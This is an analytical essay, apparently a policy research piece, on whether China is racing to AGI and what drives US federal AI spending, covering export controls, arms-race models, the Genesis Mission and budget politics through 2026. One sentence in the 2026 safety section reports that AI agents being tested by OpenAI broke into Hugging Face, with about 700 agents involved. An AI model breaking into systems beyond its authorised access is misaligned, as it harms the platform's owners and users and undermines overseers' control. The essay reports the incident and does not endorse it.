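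The 2017 plan's numerical targets, however, were economic: a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the industry ministry expected the total to have passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($172.6 billion) in 2025. That would meet the 2030 target five years early, although the ministry may count more companies as AI businesses than the planners did in 2017. RAND describes Beijing's aims for 2030 as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries. Chinese leaders therefore hope to gain about ten times as much from using AI as from selling it. They also want AI for the armed forces, but a government concerned only with its military position would have little reason to set targets for health care and farming.

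### Export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are a better test of how China reacts than AlphaGo was, because they made AI harder to develop in China without making it more useful anywhere.

Chinese policy has visibly changed. RAND reports that Beijing has supported Huawei's Ascend chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, and paid two companies, Denglin Technology and Moore Threads, to develop substitutes for Nvidia's software. Chinese AI companies have also stockpiled chips, smuggled them and built data centres abroad. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's leadership that China needed an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. This spending is hard to explain without American export controls or the fear of them, because China would have little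 reason to pay for a worse copy of software it could rely on buying.

China was already trying to make its own chips before the main American controls. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round came after Washington had begun to limit exports of chipmaking equipment in 2018 and had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and the third came after the controls of October 2022. The increase from round to round fits a reaction to tightening controls. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the 2022 controls, and that would probably have made the Chinese government keener to make chips even if it could have bought any it wanted.

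Export controls could make China more determined to develop AI and still shrink its programme, because they raise two terms in Richardson's equations. They give China a grievance in the ordinary sense of the word, which raises *h* even if the United States spends no more on AI. They also make each unit of computing more expensive, which raises the burden *b*. In the earlier example, raising *h* from 10 to 12 lifts Chinese spending from $20 billion to about $22.7 billion, but if *b* also rises from 1 to 1.2, spending falls to about $17.9 billion.

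Their effect on the form of the programme is clearer. RAND finds that a shortage of computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions. When RAND published its study in June 2025, companies had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, so much of the effort to prepare for sanctions had yet to produce better AI.

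Easing the controls did not reverse China's reaction to them. In the summer of 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. Washington could restrict sales again, so relying on American chips was still risky. By then, Chinese chipmakers also had an interest in keeping their customers.

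### "AI Plus" and the new five-year plan

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, as ECNS describes them, list robots and other "embodied" AI as a source of growth, alongside quantum technology, fusion energy and 6G. They also call for self-reliance in chips, algorithms and data. A country with slowing growth and an ageing workforce would have reason to seek growth from AI even without an American rival, but the call for self-reliance is mostly a response to the United States.

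Beijing also has a domestic political motive for developing AI, separate from economic goals and foreign rivalry. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. A government that worries about its own citizens has a reason to fund AI for surveillance and administration whatever the United States does.

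Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that economic motives and reactions to the United States overlap, rather than dividing neatly between applications and chips. It attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. A company that cannot buy enough chips to train the world's best model has good reason to specialise in cheap models and robots. The export controls may therefore have strengthened the focus on practical uses that people cite as evidence that China isn't racing.

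China's AI budget is large for a programme focused on applications. In June 2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese government programmes would invest about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) in AI that year. This is almost 0.3 percent of national output, close to the 0.4 percent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took. But the figure is a bank's estimate and includes data centres and other infrastructure for all kinds of uses, so it is weak evidence of how much Beijing spends on reaching AGI.

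### Whether China is racing to AGI

The evidence that China is not racing is mainly about the government. Rendall and colleagues argue that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race, and note that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, found that the Communist Party treats AI as one priority among many and seems mostly interested in specific applications. RAND likewise describes the discussion in Beijing as less abstract and more concerned with industry than in Washington.

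In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve. jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take this as the journal's own view, and that the article did not call for slowing down. The warning shows that Chinese officials have begun to take superintelligence seriously, which could lead them either to avoid it or to want it first. Aschenbrenner, for example, warned about an intelligence explosion but recommended racing.

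The evidence on the other side is mainly about companies. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek plans to at least double the size of every department, with the aim of being a "driving force" behind AGI, and that Zhipu plans to use money from its stock market listing for the same purpose. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist as wanting to build a long-term AGI organisation in China. He was speaking at an event that Tencent and local authorities held, and senior Beijing officials took part. The officials evidently did not object to the goal, but a government can support its companies without sharing all their ambitions.

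Some American hawks do not think China needs a crash programme. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned to invest in talent and fund research steadily. If so, China is competing hard, but steady funding is almost the opposite of a crash programme.

Chinese officials present AI as a contest. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. The article also reports that China does not intend to slow down while it is behind. But a country can want to catch up without planning to overtake, and a security minister has the same reasons as an American general to stress a foreign threat.

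China therefore seems to have several companies that want AGI and a government that helps them mainly for other reasons. This would not be a state-led AGI programme, because the companies set the goal. It could become one quickly, since China already has the researchers and data centres, and the Party could order companies to pool them.

### Whether an American crash programme would start the race

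Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The atomic bomb offers a precedent, since Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Richardson's equations show how this might happen. If the United States in the earlier example launches a crash programme that raises *g* from 10 to 20, its spending settles at about $33.3 billion. China's spending rises in response from $20 billion to about $26.7 billion, even though its own motives have not changed. Americans who had said that China was racing could cite this increase of a third as proof, although the American programme had caused it.

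Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked people during a two-week trip to China what would make the government take AGI seriously. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would do it fastest, especially if its declared goal was American dominance. This is only an informed guess from one set of conversations, but it suggests that the two countries' options differ. Washington could hardly hide a Manhattan Project for AI from Beijing, and it would be announcing a goal that Chinese leaders have not yet adopted.

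The clearest evidence that Chinese researchers react to their American competitors is a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates the post. Liu expects AI to do his work as well as he does within a year, but continues because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He also compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Manhattan Project scientists used the same argument about Germany. Liu does not speak for Beijing, and he fears an American company more than the American government, but readers in China's technology community overwhelmingly agreed with him.

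Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short version of their report, that the reasons for racing are self-defeating. They call the danger for the United States the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is why people want to race, then China has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. A system that powerful would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would let the few people who ran it override Congress and the courts. China might therefore respond with sabotage instead of matching American spending, a possibility that Richardson's equations leave out.

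One analysis describes the United States and China as in a "trust dilemma", in which both prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it thinks the other will. The table uses invented values to show how good each outcome would be for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose Washington values the outcome at 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if only the United States races, 2 if both race and 0 if only China races. If Washington thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8. At 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Holding back is the better choice when the chance is above two-thirds. A false belief that China is racing can therefore start a race that neither country wanted. Inspections can prevent one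 without being perfect, because they only need to raise Washington's confidence above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need so much computing power and electricity that intelligence agencies could spot it. This may be optimistic, since such a project could be hidden among ordinary data centres.

The argument also depends on the 3 in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 to the United States, racing would be the better choice however much Washington trusted Beijing. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that advocates of racing overestimate this value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, partly because spies might soon copy the winner's AI, and they expect a race to leave less time and money for safety research.

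### The case for racing

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarises an argument common in conversations about AI safety, that America needs to slow down but cannot unless China does, and China won't. On this view, if China is going to develop AGI whatever the United States does, American restraint would only let China win. In Richardson's terms, this is the claim that *h* is large and *l* is small. China's record partly supports the claim, because Beijing began promoting AI for economic reasons before there was much American policy to react to.

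Aschenbrenner adds that a lead makes AI safer. A country well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and can then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. This is a serious argument, because a government in a close race has less time for precautions. An American crash programme also would not necessarily provoke a Chinese one if Beijing already believes it is in a contest it must win.

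Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner does not explain how an American lead would produce an agreement. China would have to wait while the United States built a decisive weapon, and then accept American terms. The United States would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration will do so.

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that some possible AI would let one superpower dominate the world, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is still its best option after China reacts. Someone could accept the first two and reject the rest. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. An American lead over China that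 was large but not decisive might leave both countries in a long stand-off, poorer and better armed than before.

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that China's government has rejected the calls American AI companies made in September 2026 for a slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing saw them as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Supporters of racing can cite the rejection as evidence that China would race regardless, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei had asked democracies to slow down while keeping their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", partly through tighter export controls. That proposal would have kept China behind, so Beijing's rejection does not show how it would respond to an offer under which both countries held back.

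## What moves federal AI spending in the United States since 2024

American politicians of both parties want the country to stay ahead of China in AI, but federal budgets since 2024 only partly match what a government that feared China above all would do. Such a government would spend more on whatever might keep the country ahead, and would cut other things first when money was short.

### The Genesis Mission

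President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" but does not name China. It calls for an effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It provides no money, so the Energy Department must use whatever funds Congress allows to build a platform that links its supercomputers to federal scientific data and AI models.

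In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards for the Genesis Mission, but Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, noted that some of the competitions had opened in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The department had also proposed a similar programme that year, called FASST. Two senators introduced a bill to give it $2.4 billion a year, but Congress did not pass it. The department therefore wanted a programme of this kind before Trump returned to office, but FASST's supporters also mentioned China, so its history can't show what would have happened without a rival.

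In March 2026 the Energy Department invited applications for $293 million in new grants. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis from over 15 agencies, and on the same day the Energy Department named 278 winning projects, which account for only part of that money. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* lists other large contributions. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of basic research outside medicine, promised $380 million for 20 automated laboratories. The Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

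Much of this money has only been promised. Congress has not passed the 2027 budget, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) states that selecting a project does not commit the department to funding it. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, its share of national output would be about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's.

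Japan joined in June 2026 as the first foreign partner. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, if its legislature agrees. Japanese officials gave research excellence and industrial competitiveness as their reasons. None of the officials quoted mentioned China, although some press coverage presented the deal as a move against it.

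### What officials say it is for

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, often talks about rivals. He told a House committee in December 2025 that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it", because an adversary that adopted AI faster could become 1,000 times better at research. In April 2026 he named China as the adversary, telling a Washington think tank that Congress had given "fantastic support" but would have to give more to keep the United States ahead (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

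House Republicans made the same case at a hearing in July. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and "is spending accordingly", according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the same hearing a different reason. In a recording broadcast by NPR, he said a main motivation was the belief that AI could speed up science and so improve "American knowledge, industry and quality of life". The historian Patrick McCray, interviewed by Riddle (2026) for *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, thought the plan's motive was "fundamentally economic".

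Gil and Kratsios each use more than one argument for federal AI spending. Kratsios emphasised science, but he also opened his testimony by describing a global competition for technological leadership, as Kuo (2026) reports in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*. Gil cited China, but when he asked for more money in November, he said that Genesis needed it for the sake of the American economy. He has an obvious interest in using whichever argument wins funding, and he told FedScoop, in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

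Genesis's projects are a better guide to what moves the spending. The White House's July announcement lists 18 scientific challenges that Genesis will take on. Four are mainly about weapons, nuclear materials or biological threats. The rest include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, longer-lasting bridges and old telescope data, and one aims to restore American leadership in chips. None aims to build a general-purpose AI more powerful than China's. Genesis relies on American companies for general-purpose models, and by November those companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support.

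### What a government driven by fear of China would fund

Such a government would presumably train more scientists, buy more computers for them, and pay extra for faster results. The table compares this with what the White House requested for 2027. Most of the figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Those for the Office of Science, the Energy Department's main research arm, come from the committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, and the figure for the new AI office comes from FedScoop.

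| | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $8.75bn | $3.96bn | −55% |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.25bn | $7.14bn | −13% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $1.85bn | $0.85bn | −54% |
| NIST's work on AI | $56m | $73m | +30% |
| Energy Department's new AI and quantum office | none | $1.2bn | new |

The NIST cut is less severe than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added. The NSF cut, by contrast, would sharply reduce the research the agency funds. The White House proposed to take $4.8 billion from NSF in one year, almost as much as it had gathered for Genesis from more than 15 agencies. NSF expects that it would fund 7 percent of the proposals it receives, down from 18 percent, and it would spend less on AI than it planned to in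 2025.

A sincere opponent of China could still defend this. In July the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report by Kratsios's office. It argued that China now matches American research spending, "a situation America did not face even during the Cold War", and that American universities have become too slow. The proposed remedy is to move money from universities to individual scientists and new organisations that focus on AI (Chow, 2026, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*). If officials believe this argument, fear of China is changing how the United States funds science without increasing the amount.

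The numbers don't fit that defence very well. The NSF, the Office of Science and NIST would together lose about $6.9 billion, while the new AI office and NIST's AI work would gain about $1.2 billion. Some of that $1.2 billion may pay for work the Energy Department already does. The administration also hasn't spent all the money it has, which it would have done if it were in a hurry to beat China. The NSF left $1 billion, roughly a ninth of its budget, unspent when the last fiscal year ended, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026).

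Other aims seem to have mattered more, including shrinking the government and giving less money to universities that the administration dislikes. Pursuing these aims has drawbacks in a contest with China. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Liu cites, argues that the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will gain more than the one with the best model. On that view, the contest depends on skills and on ties between universities and industry, which the cuts would weaken.

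Military spending is much more consistent with fear of a rival. The Pentagon's 2027 requests for AI data centres and autonomous weapons, described earlier, are many times larger than Genesis. The Pentagon's entire AI request for 2024 was $1.8 billion. The requests define AI spending differently, but that could not explain most of the increase. Fear of China and the success of drones in Ukraine are both likely causes.

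### Two parties, two chambers and one rival

Everyone in Congress faces the same China. Where members vote differently about money, something else has to explain the difference.

Democrats also cite China, but to argue against the cuts. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, Zoe Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, suggested renaming the July hearing "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science in the People's Republic of China". She pointed out that major universities had accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, while China was recruiting American researchers. She would very probably oppose the cuts even if China were not a rival, as Democrats generally do, so China gives her a good argument for a position she already holds.

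Republicans disagree about science funding. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, for 2027, the Republicans who write House spending bills backed a 20 percent cut to the NSF, while those in the Senate proposed a modest rise. A year earlier, the White House had also asked for deep cuts to science. In January 2026, Zhang (2026) described a bipartisan deal that rejected those cuts, and the NSF lost only about 3 percent.

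The House is more generous to the Energy Department. Its 2027 bill would raise the Office of Science to $8.53 billion, while the White House wanted a cut. Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, called the office one of his high priorities, according to FASEB. His Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge, where the department runs a national laboratory. Tom Cole, who chairs the full committee, praised the bill for supporting Genesis and for reducing reliance on foreign minerals. The concern about minerals is partly about China, which refines most of the world's rare earths. But fear of China cannot explain why the same House Republicans would give more to the Energy Department's scientists and less to the NSF's, while local interests can explain some of the difference.

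Both chambers also refused to give the new AI and quantum office its own $1.2 billion. The Senate's draft allows about $468 million for Genesis work in three existing offices, so members may have objected to the new office more than to the research. But a year after the president invoked the Manhattan Project, the Energy Department was running Genesis on the previous year's budget, and Gil told reporters that a lack of money was limiting Genesis.

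The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows a similar pattern within one law. Congress passed it with votes from both parties to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. China was a large part of the argument, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. A chip shortage that had idled American car factories in 2021 was also part of it. Congress immediately provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and a tax credit for companies that built them. For science, it mostly set spending targets and left later Congresses to appropriate the money. The target for the NSF in 2027 is $18.9 billion, almost five times what the White House requested.

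The perceived threat from China was used to justify both the manufacturing subsidies and the science spending in the law, but Congress paid for only the subsidies. Those had the support of companies ready to build in Arizona, Ohio and Texas, and of governors eager to have them. This seems similar to the lobbying for Canada's AI hubs and Europe's gigafactories. The perceived threat probably got the subsidies through Congress, since American legislators rarely give manufacturers money on this scale, but it was not enough on its own to get the science funded.

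### Before and after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call". The release gave American officials more reason to fear China's progress. If that fear drives federal AI spending, the spending should have risen soon afterwards.

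Civilian spending mostly did not rise after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. In March, Congress held the NSF's 2025 budget at the previous year's level. In May, in its first budget request for the agency since R1, the White House proposed cutting NSF funding by more than half. In July, a large budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons $115 million for AI. Babin later credited the law with helping to start Genesis. The law also provided far more for drones and other weapons.

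The quickest official responses cost almost nothing. Within a month, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from government devices, and a Democrat and a Republican had introduced a bill to ban it from federal agencies' devices.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China win. On 1 July 2025 the Senate nonetheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. The senators still worried about China, but many worried more about children's safety, musicians' rights or their own states' powers.

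This is a rough test. Agencies begin work on a budget more than a year before they spend it, so alarm over R1 in January 2025 could have taken until the 2027 requests to show, and the Pentagon's request for that year did rise enormously. A new administration had also just taken office with plans to shrink the civil service. And R1 could be read as evidence that China was catching up, which is a reason to spend more, or that a good model could be cheap, which is a reason to spend less.

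### Public and private money

Stargate illustrates how small a part federal budgets play in American AI spending. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced the project alongside Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with a site at Abilene in Texas. The money was private, and Trump promised help with electricity and permits. The announcement came one day after the release of R1, too soon to have been a response to it. By September 2025 the partners had planned sites that would cost more than $400 billion.

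The table sets some public sums beside private ones. They cover different periods and only some are certain, so only their rough sizes are worth comparing.

| | Amount | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | over $5bn | Agencies' commitments, some awaiting Congress |
| Pentagon data centres and AI supercomputers, 2027 | $29.5bn | Request |
| CHIPS Act factory subsidies | $39bn | Provided by Congress in 2022 |
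| Anthropic's sale of shares, November 2026 | about $81bn | Raised from investors |
| Stargate, 2025–2029 | $500bn | Companies' plan |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | about $650bn | Companies' investment plans early in the year, mostly for AI |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | about $895bn | Securities filing of November 2026 |

The four technology companies planned to invest about 130 times as much in 2026 as the government has promised Genesis in total. They are investing mainly because they expect customers to pay. According to Fortune, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $200 million ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon contract was a little over 1 percent of that.

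Even without China, American companies would almost certainly still be building the most advanced AI they could. Much of what a rival might change therefore lies outside federal spending. Washington can affect AI without paying for it, by deciding who may buy chips, how quickly companies can connect data centres to the grid, and what rules they must follow.

Rivalry with China has most clearly influenced chip policy. Export controls exist because of it, and the factory subsidies would probably have been smaller without it. Its influence on energy spending is less clear. Officials say America needs more power stations to win the AI race, and the largest Genesis award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to build nuclear plants faster. But companies would want the electricity anyway, and towns would still want the jobs.

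The federal government compares its AI plans to the Manhattan Project, but secrecy has changed less than that comparison might suggest. The Genesis order requires the Energy Department to vet the platform's users and protect its data, while the leading companies still do their research in private laboratories and sell the results to the public. If Washington believed that stolen models would give China a decisive advantage, it would probably have imposed military-style security on those laboratories by now, as Aschenbrenner expected it to.

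Private investors may also have put more into data centres because they expected a government worried about China to keep regulation light and permits quick. Nobody knows how much more. If fear of China does increase AI spending in this way, the increase would appear in company accounts rather than federal budgets.

### Safety and domestic politics in 2026

Until 2026, officials who opposed AI regulation could usually argue that it would help China. That argument has since become somewhat less persuasive, although officials in Washington do not consider China less important.

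In June Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CoinGeek. An earlier proposal had allowed 90 days. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in what OpenAI called a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

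On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. By asking for an international effort, they accepted that rivalry limits what one country can do alone.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes a law that would require the leading American companies to assess the risks of their models and admit outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A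 wait of two or three months is short enough for the United States to keep a lead of several months over China, so his plan makes concessions to both safety and the rivalry.

According to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules to keep out smaller competitors. He could have made this domestic objection even if China had no AI. But he has also often warned about losing to China, so the phrase does not show that he has stopped considering the rivalry.

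The White House took a middle course on 29 September, when Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

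Safety concerns and public opinion therefore seem able to move American policy even while the perceived threat from China remains as high as before. The break-in cannot be the whole explanation, because the June order came first. Diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation either, although Trump and Xi agreed on their safety channel in the same month as the accord. The commitments also place little burden on companies. None requires a company to stop training a model, and they may be voluntary because of the race. A binding law that delayed American companies by several months would be a harder test of whether safety can prevail when it conflicts with winning the race.

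So far these concerns have changed rules much more than spending. The White House's 2027 request would give $27 million, up from about $11 million, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a very small office within NIST that tests advanced models. Even here, the administration justified most of the increase by promising American "dominance over foreign competitors", and part of the office's work is to test foreign models.

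### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. None of these concerns depends on a foreign rival, and the concern about electricity bills could make data centres harder to build, whatever China does.

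The new majority may write most of the 2027 budget. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate's spending committee, wants another short extension into January. Rosa DeLauro, her House counterpart, has insisted on stopping a proposed rule that would give political appointees more control over federal money. Lofgren will probably chair the House Science Committee and plans close oversight of the NSF, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026).

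The party in charge will change within weeks while China remains the rival, which will allow another useful comparison. If the NSF's budget recovers in 2027, the election will be a better explanation than China's actions. Military AI could be the more interesting case. Republicans have used reconciliation, which lets a bare majority pass budget measures, to add defence money without Democratic votes, but they lose that option in January. The Senate's draft defence bill has already moved $69 billion from reconciliation into the ordinary defence budget, which needs support from both parties. Democrats who say they fear China will then have to decide how much of the Pentagon's AI spending to support.
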